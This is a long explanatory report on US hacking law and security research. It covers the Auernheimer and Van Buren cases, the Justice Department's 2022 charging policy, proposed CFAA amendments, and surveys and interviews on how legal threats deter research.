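While the program was still running, Auernheimer emailed journalists about it. Some of them contacted AT&T, which closed the hole immediately. Auernheimer gave the full list to Ryan Tate of the news site Gawker to back up his story. Tate's June 9 article named some of the people affected but showed only a few addresses and ICC-IDs, all redacted.

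### From misdemeanor to felony

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with conspiring to access AT&T's servers without authorization and obtain information. To raise the maximum sentence from one year to five, they alleged that he had acted to further a second crime, a violation of New Jersey's hacking law.

The New Jersey law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorization and then knowingly or recklessly discloses data or personal identifying information. The federal charge already covered the unauthorized access, so only the disclosure turned the misdemeanor into a felony. Auernheimer and Spitler disclosed the data only to the Gawker reporter. A researcher who shows a journalist real records to prove that a flaw exists could face the same increase in punishment.

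A second count alleged that Auernheimer committed identity fraud by using other people's ICC-IDs and passing on their email addresses without lawful authority. Judge Susan Wigenton refused to dismiss the case in October 2012. Wigenton (2012) described the slurper as a program "designed to exploit" AT&T's login feature. After a five-day trial, the jury found Auernheimer guilty on both counts, and Wigenton sentenced him to 41 months. Spitler had agreed to plead guilty in 2011, according to Ifrah Law's *Andrew Auernheimer Appeals Hacking Conviction in This Internet Law Case* (2013).

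### The wrong courthouse

On April 11, 2014, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, vacated Auernheimer's conviction because he should not have been tried in that state. The Constitution requires a criminal trial to be held in the state and district where the crime occurred. Judge Chagares, writing for a three-judge panel, found that neither of the acts that make up the federal offense, accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information, had happened in New Jersey. Spitler was in San Francisco, Auernheimer was in Fayetteville, Arkansas, and AT&T's servers were in Dallas and Atlanta. The reporter was not in New Jersey either.

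The government's main link to the state was that about 4,500 of the 114,000 addresses belonged to residents. Chagares answered that this part of the Act punishes what an intruder does, regardless of how it affects the people whose information it is. He noted that the damage provisions are different, because a crime defined by the damage it causes may be tried where the damage occurs. The government also argued that Auernheimer had failed to get the residents' permission, and the court replied that he had no legal duty to ask them.

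Finally, prosecutors suggested that trying Auernheimer in Newark had not harmed him and had even helped him, because his volunteer lawyer had an easy commute from Brooklyn. The court pointed out that the government had brought him more than a thousand miles to be tried.

The ruling gives researchers some protection. A popular online service has users in every state, so if a user's home in a state were enough to bring a case there, prosecutors could choose whichever court and state hacking law suited them best. After the decision, courts in the Third Circuit require a closer connection for an access charge. But prosecutors might have brought a similar felony charge in California, Arkansas, Texas or Georgia, using that state's hacking law instead.

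Chagares acknowledged that the appeal raised new issues "of great public importance" but decided only the one about location. He did not decide whether requesting a page counts as unauthorized access when the server will send it to anyone who supplies the right number, or whether imitating an iPad browser makes a difference. He also left open whether using an ICC-ID in this way is identity fraud and whether prosecutors could try Auernheimer again elsewhere.

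The court came closest to an answer in a footnote. It noted that New Jersey law requires proof that the defendant got around a password or another code-based barrier, and that the trial had produced no evidence of this. Chagares wrote that the slurper "simply accessed the publicly facing portion" of the login page and collected information that AT&T had published by accident. Defense lawyers can quote the footnote, but it concerns state law, and the court said there that it did not need to resolve the point.

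### Was Auernheimer a researcher?

Auernheimer maintained that he was helping AT&T with its security. Without guessing or stealing any password, he and Spitler had found a real flaw that exposed a great many people, and AT&T repaired it as soon as reporters asked about it. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that the two men had emailed victims to tell them about the breach, which a thief would have little reason to do. About a dozen security researchers signed a brief calling for Auernheimer's release.

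A handful of addresses would have proved the flaw, but Auernheimer's group took 114,000. AT&T said that nobody from the group had contacted it about the problem, and Auernheimer went to the press while the program was still collecting data. He then gave the whole list to a reporter he didn't know and relied on him to keep it private. The group's chat logs also included talk of gain, but Chagares's opinion does not mention them, and prosecutors did not base the felony charge on the part of the Act that covers private financial gain. There was no evidence that the men gave the data to anyone except the reporter.

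Spitler's first few changed digits look like security research, even if he had started out looking for a cheap data plan. The two men's later conduct does not fit the usual meaning of good faith, which includes taking care to avoid harming the people affected. But the charge, like the one the electricity customer could face, did not depend on whether they were doing research or acting in good faith, and that is a problem for everyone else. The court described the access offense as complete even if the offender "never looks at the information and immediately destroys it".

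### Researchers in 2013

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told SC Media, a trade publication, about undergraduates who had asked for his advice that year. They were studying a state's toll collection system as an academic project and had obtained proprietary information by entering particular commands into a form on a public web page. Green's first thought was to find a lawyer. "How do we keep these kids out of jail?" he recalled thinking. The students stopped the project.

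Green compared what they had done to typing "password" into a password field and said it required no hacking. A prosecutor might have disagreed, since commands typed into a form can make a server do things its operator never intended, and guessing a password is a standard example of breaking in. Green's account is still good evidence of deterrence because it describes a specific project that the students gave up after a promising result, although nobody had threatened them.

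Other researchers described similar decisions. Brendan O'Connor, a law student and security consultant who wrote the brief in support of Auernheimer, had built cheap sensors that could track people across a city by their Wi-Fi signals. He believed that the law allowed him to test the sensors on the public, but he tested them only on devices he controlled. Charlie Miller, known for finding flaws in Apple products, said that he would no longer test anything outside his own computer, which ruled out online services. Shane McDougall destroyed four and a half months of code for a tool that gathered information from many websites. He admitted that he had acted in a fit of paranoia and said he would probably rebuild the tool if Auernheimer won his appeal.

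SC Media chose these people for an article about fear, and they were thinking about more than one case. Auernheimer was sentenced two months after the suicide of Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors had charged under the same Act for conduct other than security research. Public research also continued, and the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas had a record 110 talks on its program that summer. But O'Connor said that speakers had become reluctant to go the last "three percent" and explain what their findings would mean in practice.

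### How much two prosecutions can prove

Very few people have gone to prison in the United States for good-faith security research. McDanel is a clear example, and Auernheimer is at best a doubtful one. SC Media reported in 2013 that disputes with manufacturers had rarely led to an arrest. The exception it gave was Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian encryption expert charged under copyright law in 2001, though prosecutors later dropped the charges. Someone who takes little data and reports a flaw privately is much more likely to receive a lawyer's letter than to be prosecuted.

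Still, the number of convictions is a poor measure of the law's effect. It leaves out investigations that end without charges, which can still make someone lose a job or a business. The number would also stay low if the law frightened people away from the riskiest work, since prosecutors cannot charge Miller over services he has decided not to test. People who go ahead cannot estimate the penalty in advance, because victims' losses weigh heavily in federal sentencing and, as Pfefferkorn notes, courts tend to accept whatever figure the victim submits.

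The reversals gave researchers little guidance on what was legal. McDanel won because prosecutors changed their minds after he had served his time, and five years later another court accepted much the same theory they had first used against him. Auernheimer's conviction was overturned thirteen months after his sentencing because the trial had been held in the wrong place. Even after that ruling, a lawyer could not have told Green's students whether their commands were legal, and McDougall, who had been waiting for Auernheimer to win, still did not know whether it was safe to rebuild his code.

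## The Van Buren ruling and the 2022 federal charging policy

The Supreme Court decided its first case under the CFAA in June 2021. The defendant, Nathan Van Buren, was a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a license plate for money. His appeal required the Court to decide what "exceeds authorized access" means in the statute. In May 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy directing prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research.

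### A license-plate search for money

Van Buren had asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office. To test Van Buren, the FBI had Albo offer him around $5,000 to look up a woman in the state's law enforcement database. Albo claimed he had met her at a strip club and wanted to be sure she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren logged in from his patrol car with his own valid credentials and found an entry the FBI had created for the test.

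Van Buren's department had trained him not to use the database for personal reasons, so he knew he was breaking the department's rules. Prosecutors told the jury that this also broke the CFAA. The jury convicted him, the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Georgia, upheld the conviction.

### What "so" refers to

Both sides agreed that Van Buren was entitled to obtain license-plate records from the database. They disagreed about the word "so" in the part of the Act's definition that covers information the user "is not entitled so to obtain".

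Van Buren's lawyers argued that "so" refers to the only method the definition has mentioned, using a computer that one may access. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Barrett (2021) illustrated this reading with two folders. An employee who may open Folder Y commits no offense by taking a file from it, whatever her purpose. She breaks the law if she takes a file from Folder X, which she may not open. The government argued that "so" covered all the circumstances in which she obtained the file. On that reading, she could lawfully open Folder Y in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help write a résumé to send to a competitor.

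The majority agreed with Van Buren and reversed the conviction. The government had objected that his reading made the word "so" superfluous. Barrett answered that without it, someone who hacked into personnel files could claim he was entitled to them because the human resources office would have given him paper copies. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on the word "entitled" and argued that in property law, a person's right to use someone else's belongings depends on the circumstances. Barrett replied that Congress had written a computer-crime law partly because the older law had failed to cover computer crimes.

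She also wrote that if breaking any computer-use rule were a crime, as the government's reading implied, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal, and so might a person who embellished an online dating profile. Criminal liability would also depend on how private parties worded their rules. A police officer who searched a database for private purposes could be prosecuted if the department banned using the database for those purposes, but not if it banned only using information from the database for them.

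### The researchers' brief and Voatz's brief

Security researchers had a large stake in the case because, if breaking the terms of service meant exceeding authorized access, a vendor could make research on its product a federal crime by adding a sentence to a contract. A group led by the EFF filed a brief on this point in 2020, warning that the broad reading would discourage research into voting systems and medical devices. Its backers included the Center for Democracy & Technology and the security companies Bugcrowd, Rapid7, SCYTHE and Tenable, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

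Voatz, which makes a mobile voting app, asked the Court to keep the Act broad. Its brief, quoted by SecurityWeek, argued that authorized parties such as "private consulting firms and participants in organized 'bug bounty' programs" could do the necessary testing. A group of security specialists responded in an open letter that Voatz had misrepresented widely accepted practices in research and disclosure, according to CyberScoop's *Security researchers slam Voatz brief to the Supreme Court on anti-hacking law*.

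Voatz had a point about live systems, since the operator of an election server has good reason to want to know who is probing it and when. But a company that chooses its own testers can also choose what they examine and require them to keep quiet about what they find. The MBTA, for example, would probably not have hired three students to show that anyone could add $655 to a subway ticket. Voters also have an interest in learning about flaws that a voting company would prefer not to discuss, and under Voatz's rule they would depend on the company's willingness to pay someone to look for them.

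The researchers got the narrow reading they wanted, but no rule that protects research. Van Buren won despite his corrupt motive because motive does not decide whether access is authorized. For the same reason, a good motive does not help a researcher who enters a part of a system that is closed to her.

### Gates up or down

Most researchers who test other people's servers are outsiders, so the Act's ban on access "without authorization" matters to them at least as much as the clause Van Buren was charged under. Under Barrett's reading of both clauses, a court asks whether a gate is up or down, meaning whether a person can enter the computer and then whether they can enter a particular area of it, such as a file, folder or database. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that to violate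 the Act, a person has to bypass a gate that is down and that they aren't supposed to bypass.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* does not settle which limits make access to a computer unauthorized. In footnote 8, Justice Barrett declined to decide whether only technical limits count or whether courts should also look at "limits contained in contracts or policies". Kerr had urged the Court to count only limits built into the code.

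This matters when a vendor leaves a folder of diagnostic files open on its support site but its terms forbid customers from ever entering it. A customer who opens the folder has not violated the Act if only code can restrict access, but she may have committed a crime if a contract can too. The vendor could not rely on a rule about her purpose, since the Court rejected those, but it could argue that a flat ban on entry is different. Brookings' *Reining in overly broad interpretations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* judged the risk of overly broad readings to be lower after the ruling but not gone.

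### Terms of service, guessed addresses and logins

A researcher might open two accounts on a social network under invented names to test whether one can read the other's private messages, even though the site's terms forbid false names. Before 2021, in parts of the country that followed the broad reading, a prosecutor could have argued that breaking this rule alone exceeded her authorized access. That argument is now very weak, because Barrett gave using a pseudonym on Facebook as an example of what the law should not reach. The company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. If the test succeeds and she then reads messages in someone else's account, that creates a greater legal risk than the false names.

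The main case on pages that anyone can open without an account is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of it to employers. LinkedIn demanded that it stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019, and did so again in April 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. It reasoned that a site open to the public has no gates to raise or lower. But the court was deciding only whether hiQ should keep its access during the lawsuit, and the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A researcher who collects public pages is therefore fairly safe from the CFAA in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, but much less safe from a contract claim.

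The case of the electricity customer who changed the account number in a web address is less clear. The server ran no check on the bills she opened, so on Kerr's view the gate was up. The company would answer that other people's accounts were "off limits" to her, the phrase Barrett used to sum up the holding, and that she knew it. That phrase leaves open whether an area can be off limits when the software lets everyone in. *Van Buren* gave the customer a better argument than she had before, but her lawyer still could not promise that it would win.

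The ruling is easiest to apply when a researcher gets past a login. Suppose a researcher reads in a manual that a device ships with the password "admin", tries it on a clinic's server and gets in. The clinic should have changed the password, but the login was still a closed gate, and she opened it with credentials nobody had given her. In another footnote, the Supreme Court noted that Congress banned trafficking in passwords in the same year that it defined exceeding authorized access. The Court took this as a sign that authorization depends on whether a user's credentials get them past the gate. The ruling therefore did not protect this researcher, even if she logged out at once and phoned the clinic.

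### The charging policy of May 2022

Barrett had criticized the Justice Department for telling prosecutors, in its earlier guidance, only that a case based on broken terms of service "may not be warranted". On May 19, 2022, the department replaced that guidance with a *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy in its manual for federal prosecutors. The policy set firmer rules and, for the first time, included an instruction about security research.

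Prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct consisted of good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to. The department took its definition from a copyright rule. The definition has three parts:

- The person accessed a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
- The person worked in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
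- The person used the resulting information primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

The department excluded anyone who looks for security holes in order to extort the owners, even if that person calls the work research.

The electricity customer needs this protection because she did what the policy gives as an example of a case prosecutors may still bring: she was allowed to use only her own account on a web service and accessed someone else's. A lawyer could argue that the bills were never separate accounts in the technical sense the policy requires, because no access check protected them. She also has a strong case that she acted in good faith, since she stopped early and reported the flaw at once. The clinic's visitor would probably qualify too, which makes the policy more generous than the Court's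 ruling for people who get past a login.

Andrew Auernheimer probably would not qualify. Collecting 114,000 email addresses is hard to describe as designed to avoid harm, and his partner was at first looking for a way to use a cheap data plan, which is hard to reconcile with "solely". That word could also cause problems for honest researchers, many of whom hope for a bug bounty or a publication, because the department did not explain how far a second motive disqualifies them. Asking about rewards in the same message that reports a flaw is not extortion, but a nervous company might tell the police that it is.

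It is also unclear whether the policy would have protected Bret McDanel. He was prosecuted for harmful transmission, which the policy's detailed conditions for charging "without authorization" don't cover. The instruction on good-faith research applies to CFAA prosecutions generally, so it could still have helped him. But the definition of such research starts with "accessing a computer", and McDanel's alleged crime was telling people what he knew. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said when announcing the policy that the department had "never been interested in prosecuting" good-faith research, a claim that is hard to reconcile with McDanel's prosecution.

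The policy also addresses the question left open in footnote 8. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into separate areas, and they may not base the charge on violations of a public website's terms of service. The department kept a narrow exception for contracts that bar a person from particular files in all circumstances, which could affect employees or contractors who test systems at work.

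If an owner clearly revokes permission in writing and the recipient understands the letter, the department considers any later access unauthorized. A month before the policy, the Ninth Circuit had taken a different view of public pages in *hiQ*. For other systems, a vendor that receives an unwelcome report can strengthen a future criminal case by sending the researcher a demand to stop. A researcher who keeps testing after that would have to rely on good faith alone.

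Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act. If the section advises against alleging that someone exceeded authorized access, they need approval from the deputy attorney general's office to do so anyway. These steps may protect researchers as much as the definition does, because an inexperienced prosecutor has to consult a specialist before charging an unusual case.

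### Who can ignore the policy

A defendant cannot get a case dismissed by showing that prosecutors violated the policy, because the Department of Justice wrote that the section is solely guidance for its own lawyers and creates no right enforceable in court. Judges can still read the Act more broadly than the department does. The instruction is that prosecutors "should" decline, depending on the evidence, so a researcher who kept poor notes is in a weaker position than one who recorded each step and the reason for it.

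The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in its alert *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA or on state hacking laws. This is a serious gap because most threats against researchers come from companies, which can still sue.

State and county officials can also act on their own, as Missouri's governor had shown with his threats against a reporter. The journalist Danny Bradbury describes a case in Iowa that went further. The state had hired the security company Coalfire to test its courthouses, including their physical security. When two Coalfire testers entered a courthouse in Dallas County, the county had them charged with burglary and trespass, and they faced up to seven years in prison. The county later reduced the charges and then dropped them. One of the men, Justin Wynn, said that the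 arrest record still made it harder to get clients' approval for new work. He had not broken a hacking law, and a federal policy on computer crime could not have helped him. But the case shows that one authority may disregard another's permission even when testers have a contract, which most independent researchers lack.

Cathy Gellis, a lawyer who advises on technology policy, told Bradbury that the policy was a step in the right direction but left the law itself unchanged. A new attorney general can rewrite the manual without asking Congress. It is uncertain whether the 2022 text is still in force in late 2026. A law casebook dated Fall 2026 includes the Department of Justice's *Justice Manual, Section 9-48.000* on its reading list, which suggests that the section still exists but is weak evidence of its current wording. Anyone planning to rely on the policy should check the manual first.

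### Proposals to change the Act

Only Congress can give researchers a protection that binds courts and private plaintiffs. One approach is a safe harbor tied to how a researcher reports a flaw. Etcovitch and van der Merwe (2018), in *Coming in from the Cold*, designed one that would cover both the CFAA and section 1201 of the copyright law:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor before telling anyone else.
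2. The two sides classify how serious it is, and the classification determines the publication schedule. If they disagree about it, a dispute process settles the matter.
3. The researcher waits for the agreed time so that the vendor can prepare a fix.
4. The researcher may then publish, whether or not the vendor has fixed anything, and faces neither a lawsuit nor criminal charges.

The last step would shift power toward researchers, since a vendor could no longer hold up publication by never finishing a patch. It would also have given the MBTA and the MIT students a timetable to argue over instead of an emergency hearing on a Saturday. But Etcovitch and van der Merwe wrote their proposal for academics, who have to publish to advance their careers. They thought others could adapt it, but as written it would not cover a reporter, a customer or a former employee. Someone who finds a flaw by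 chance, as the electricity customer did, would also have to learn a classification system to be sure of being protected.

Pfefferkorn would instead change the rules on monetary loss. Barrett wrote in *Van Buren* that the Act's definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms" such as corrupted files. Pfefferkorn reviewed later decisions and found that lower courts followed this remark only where their own precedents already favored a narrow definition. A narrow definition might rule out many suits against researchers, because a vendor that merely repairs a reported flaw has suffered no technological harm. Elsewhere, the definition can be much broader. A federal court in Virginia had earlier allowed a company to count what it spent on suing Comcast to find out which subscriber had accessed its files.

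Under her proposal, repair costs alone would no longer meet the $5,000 threshold. A company could still recover its losses if a tester crashed its server, but vendors would lose the easiest way to sue over harmless research. They might look for another. The electricity company, for example, could claim that it spent most of its fifty hours searching logs to see what the customer had read, and a judge would then have to decide which work counted as investigating an intrusion and which as repairing a flaw.

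Under her fee-shifting rule, plaintiffs who fell short of the threshold could have to pay the defendant's legal fees. The rule would matter most before anyone files a suit, because a researcher's lawyer could answer a threatening letter by pointing out that a company with a weak claim might have to pay both sides' fees. Neither amendment would protect anyone from prosecution, so researchers would still need the charging policy or a safe harbor.

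Congress has considered narrower ideas. Aaron's Law, a 2013 bill named after Aaron Swartz, would have settled the question the Court later raised in footnote 8 by limiting unauthorized access to knowingly getting around a technical or physical barrier. Neither that bill nor a second version in 2015 reached a vote. A 2017 bill on the security of internet-connected devices would have exempted good-faith research on devices bought by the federal government from both the CFAA and section 1201. Congress passed a law with nearly the same name in 2020, but without the exemption. In August 2024, Park and Albert were still calling for the law to "carve out specific exemptions for security research" and to give people a better chance to show they had no criminal intent.

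## What surveys and interviews find about deterred research

The proposals to amend the CFAA assume that legal risk stops useful research. Much of the evidence comes from individual stories, such as that of the students who asked Matthew Green for advice and then dropped their project. Several groups have tried to collect evidence more systematically, which is difficult because projects that nobody started leave no record and people who kept a flaw secret have reasons not to talk about it.

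### Interviews about 130 projects

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the most detailed account. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to disclose.io's summary, *Above the Parapets*.

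Some interviewees had abandoned projects, kept results to themselves or left a research area. One who had withdrawn a conference talk said, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk, and some felt a duty to report even flaws they had found by accident.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes the personal harm interviewees suffered. One lost weight after receiving legal threats over graduate school research and expected to be "sued into oblivion". Another spent many months in jail. Threats disrupted people's work even when the legal basis was doubtful and the company never followed through. One lawyer said that vendors often dropped the matter as soon as a lawyer replied, which suggests that access to a lawyer can determine whether a weak threat succeeds.

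Researchers also doubted that recent improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, for example, is nonbinding.

### Stockpiled flaws

Some interviewees had found flaws and told nobody, because they feared the legal consequences of reporting them. Park and Thomas call this stockpiling. The vendor cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and the researcher becomes a target for hacking, bribery and coercion by criminals and spies who want the information.

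One interviewee in *Above the Parapets* said a mysterious person had offered a large sum for the researcher's stockpile and silence. The researcher was tempted, because the money would have been enough to move the whole family to a better neighborhood, but did not sell. Three interviewees described offers of this kind, and some could not tell who was behind them.

disclose.io's summary goes too far when it describes stockpiling as happening "at scale". Three offers among 36 people are alarming, but nobody knows how many researchers keep such stockpiles or how many flaws are in them. An estimate would also need to separate flaws that researchers withheld out of fear from flaws they never got around to writing up.

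### Contract law ahead of hacking law

Interviewees named contract law as a source of risk far more often than any other. The CFAA came next, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), defamation, the British Computer Misuse Act and fraud.

Pisaniello and colleagues explain that essential research often risks breaching a product's terms of service, some of which severely restrict independent study and the reporting of results. Researchers risk defamation claims when a company says that a negative finding is false. They can also face fraud claims when they create accounts under invented identities, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) adds that governments may have both the means and the motive to use criminal law against research into disinformation or the security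 of their own services.

If contracts are the most common worry, narrowing the CFAA would leave much of the problem in place. But the ranking reflects how often people mentioned a law, and a law that few people mention can still be a serious worry for those who do, particularly if it carries a prison sentence. The interviewees also included people who study social media platforms, whose work constantly raises terms-of-service issues. And some of the incidents took place before 2021, when breaking those terms could also support a CFAA claim in parts of the United States, where contract law and hacking law were therefore hardly separate risks.

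The interviews describe how legal risk changes what researchers do, but they cannot show how common those changes are. Park, in *Research on legal risk experiences*, invited people on disclose.io's forum to describe good or bad experiences, including any in which they "had to think seriously about legal risks". This was broader than a call for victims, but people who had never worried about the law had no reason to respond, and people who had left the field were probably harder to reach. Pisaniello and colleagues themselves say that the data are not comparable in a quantitative sense.

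### A survey of researchers and journalists

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) does give percentages, from a survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists conducted between December 20, 2025 and January 18, 2026. Zack Whittaker and the pseudonymous "Dissent Doe", who writes for DataBreaches.net, are both journalists.

When Doe and Whittaker asked respondents whether anyone had threatened "you (or your employer)" with legal action, 69% said yes. But only 52% of researchers and 55% of journalists reported receiving a threat themselves. Doe and Whittaker do not explain the gap, which amounts to about 18 people in a sample of 112. The mention of employers probably accounts for it, since an analyst whose company received a lawyer's letter could answer yes to the broader question even if nobody had ever written to her.

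The lower figure better reflects how often these respondents faced threats personally. The higher one still matters because some respondents said their employers had decided to retract work to avoid a lawsuit. Among the respondents in the 69%, 79% reported a verbal or indirect threat, such as an email or a call, and 69% reported a formal demand or letter. Only 8% reported a lawsuit, so most disputes apparently stayed out of court.

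Of the people who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Doe and Whittaker find this encouraging, but more than a third retracted or changed something at least once. Some of them had no lawyer or employer to support them, and one news outlet retracted a story to avoid revealing a source in court. A retraction may also correct a real mistake, so the public did not necessarily lose something each time. The 63% figure also does not cover work that people gave up before publishing it.

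In answer to a later, more direct question, 49 people (44%) said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. But the question covered threats of all kinds, including those from criminals, which 31% of the researchers and half of the journalists had received. One researcher's organization refused for a while to mention a particular gang in public because it feared the gang would attack staff or their families. Changing the hacking laws would not have removed that fear. Respondents did not report their fear of lawyers and their fear of gangs separately, so nobody can tell how much of the 44% is due to law.

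Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey on their own websites and on social media as a survey about threats. They expected people who had received threats to be more willing to respond, and were somewhat surprised that 23% of respondents had never received any. The sample may still be unrepresentative, since people who had never been threatened could have been much less likely to take part.

### Asking companies for permission

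In 2017, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues asked how often security researchers receive legal threats, and reported the results in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. Doe and Whittaker, whose survey came later, believed theirs was the first to assess this. The 2017 study was a response to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which had argued that there was little evidence of researchers giving up good-faith tests because of the DMCA. The group had also claimed that almost all software companies had procedures for working with outsiders.

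To test the second claim, the team recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations. The four wrote to 75 makers of consumer technology, asking each for permission to test one product. If a company did not answer the emails, three of them sent a letter to its lawyers.

The team left out 16 companies that might never have received the request, and six where the exchange broke down, mostly because the company wanted a phone call. The other 53 responded as follows:

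| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gave permission | 15 |
| Refused | 5 |
| Replied but never decided | 10 |
| Did not reply | 23 |

Academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from only 2 of 20. Permission usually came with conditions. Four companies wanted control over what the researcher published, and two required a confidentiality agreement. One company that refused wrote, "As a policy, we don't give permissions outside company-sponsored hacks." Voatz later recommended much the same arrangement to the Supreme Court.

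The results cast doubt on the trade group's claim, at least for consumer products. They are weaker evidence about the danger of being sued, because ignoring a stranger's email is not a legal threat. The gap between academics and independents also depends on just four people, and the academics wrote to a larger share of publicly traded companies. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspected that academics were better protected because university lawyers would defend them. The people Park and Thomas later interviewed were less confident. They had more bad than good experiences with their institutions' lawyers, and those who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

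The team also had trouble finding people willing to send the letters. Three researchers agreed to take part but later withdrew, two of whom feared retribution from companies they often dealt with. Some of their projects also depended on money from such companies. Researchers may therefore avoid conflict with a company for commercial reasons, even when no law is involved.

### Decisions not to study a product

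For the survey half of the study, the team invited 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 gave usable answers. The invitation mentioned the challenges researchers face but not legal threats. To keep the question about legal concerns from standing out, the team mixed it in random order with four questions about other possible obstacles, such as a lack of time or data. This design makes the survey less likely than Doe and Whittaker's to have attracted mainly people with a grievance. The response rate was 8%, however, so respondents may still have differed from those who ignored the invitation.

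Over 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with this statement as with the average statement about another obstacle. Twenty-two percent had been threatened with legal action, and two had been defendants in court.

The threats had mixed effects. Half of the people who had received one strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target, but 29% strongly disagreed. One respondent took the threat as an attempt to scare him into silence and "did the exact opposite". More than 15 respondents described giving up research on a target. One destroyed his notes. Another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", an account of stockpiling given nine years before Park and Thomas published their interviews.

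The share of the 110 respondents who reported being affected also varied with the wording of the question, from about a quarter to well over a third. When the team asked people who had feared legal action whether that fear had stopped or changed a project, about 29 said yes, roughly 26% of the whole sample. But a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. Perhaps they ruled out risky products so early that they never had anything to fear.

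The 2017 and 2026 surveys reached different people in different ways, and respondents in 2026 knew from the announcement that the subject was threats. The difference between 22% in 2017 and roughly 50% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that threats have more than doubled.

### Worry, ethics and fear of the law

A year after the 2017 study, Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology reported on interviews with twenty researchers. They found interviewees by asking a few researchers to suggest others, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Half were academics, according to the center's announcement, which Schneier (2018) reproduced in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*. Interviewees could also describe the experiences of people they knew, so two of them may have described the same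 incident.

The center singled out the CFAA among the legal concerns, while contract law ranked first in Park and Thomas's interviews. The 2021 *Van Buren* ruling might explain part of this difference. But the two groups of interviewees were small and selected differently, and Park and Thomas also asked about projects from long before the ruling.

Hall and Adams found that researchers followed rules they set for themselves. When they scanned the internet, for example, they labeled their equipment so that the owners of scanned machines could find out what was happening, and they collected little or no data. Such habits make a chilling effect hard to measure, because a researcher who leaves strangers' data alone out of respect for their privacy behaves the same way as one who fears prosecution. Some interviewees avoided projects or kept tools private because they thought the work could harm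 people, and few would want the law changed to remove that kind of restraint.

Worry about the law does not always stop people from reporting flaws. In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, surveyed 414 researchers. In NTIA's *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* (2016), 60% were concerned about legal action when they disclose a flaw, yet 92% practiced some form of coordinated disclosure. The group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but could change how people disclose, as quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*. Counting all 60% as people whom the law stopped from reporting flaws would greatly exaggerate the harm.

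### What nobody has measured

Judging by these studies, legal risk almost certainly deters some good-faith research. People interviewed or surveyed years apart describe the same reactions: avoiding certain products, dropping projects, withholding flaws or publishing anonymously. Several gave up specific work, which is stronger evidence than a general statement of concern.

Nobody knows how much research is lost. The surveys asked whether something had ever happened, so a person who skipped one product in twenty years counts the same as one who drops a project every month. They also don't show whether the abandoned work would have found anything important. It is even less certain how much of the effect comes from hacking laws, because the 2017 survey asked about legal concerns in general and the 2026 survey asked about threats of any kind.

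A better study would start with a random sample of people credited in public vulnerability records. Paying them to respond would help bring in those without strong feelings about the law. Interviewers would ask how many projects each person had considered over the past year, how many they had dropped, and why. They would also ask which law, if any, had worried them and whether they would have gone ahead without it. The answers would give the share of considered projects that were dropped and a rough estimate of how many were dropped because of hacking law. Because everyone in the records has already disclosed at least one flaw, the study would also need a sample of students and former researchers to reach people who were deterred before they published anything.

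People can be wrong about their own reasons, so the interviewers could also describe an imaginary project and randomly vary its details. Some participants would read that the product's terms forbid testing, and others that the law protects good-faith research. Comparing how many in each group say they would go ahead would show how much each detail affects their stated intentions. A real change in the law would be a stronger test. *Above the Parapets* reports that the British government committed in late 2025 to revising the Computer Misuse Act. If it does, someone could compare how many flaws researchers report in Britain and in similar countries before and after the change, but they would have to start counting before the new law takes effect.

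### Unreported flaws and faster AI tools

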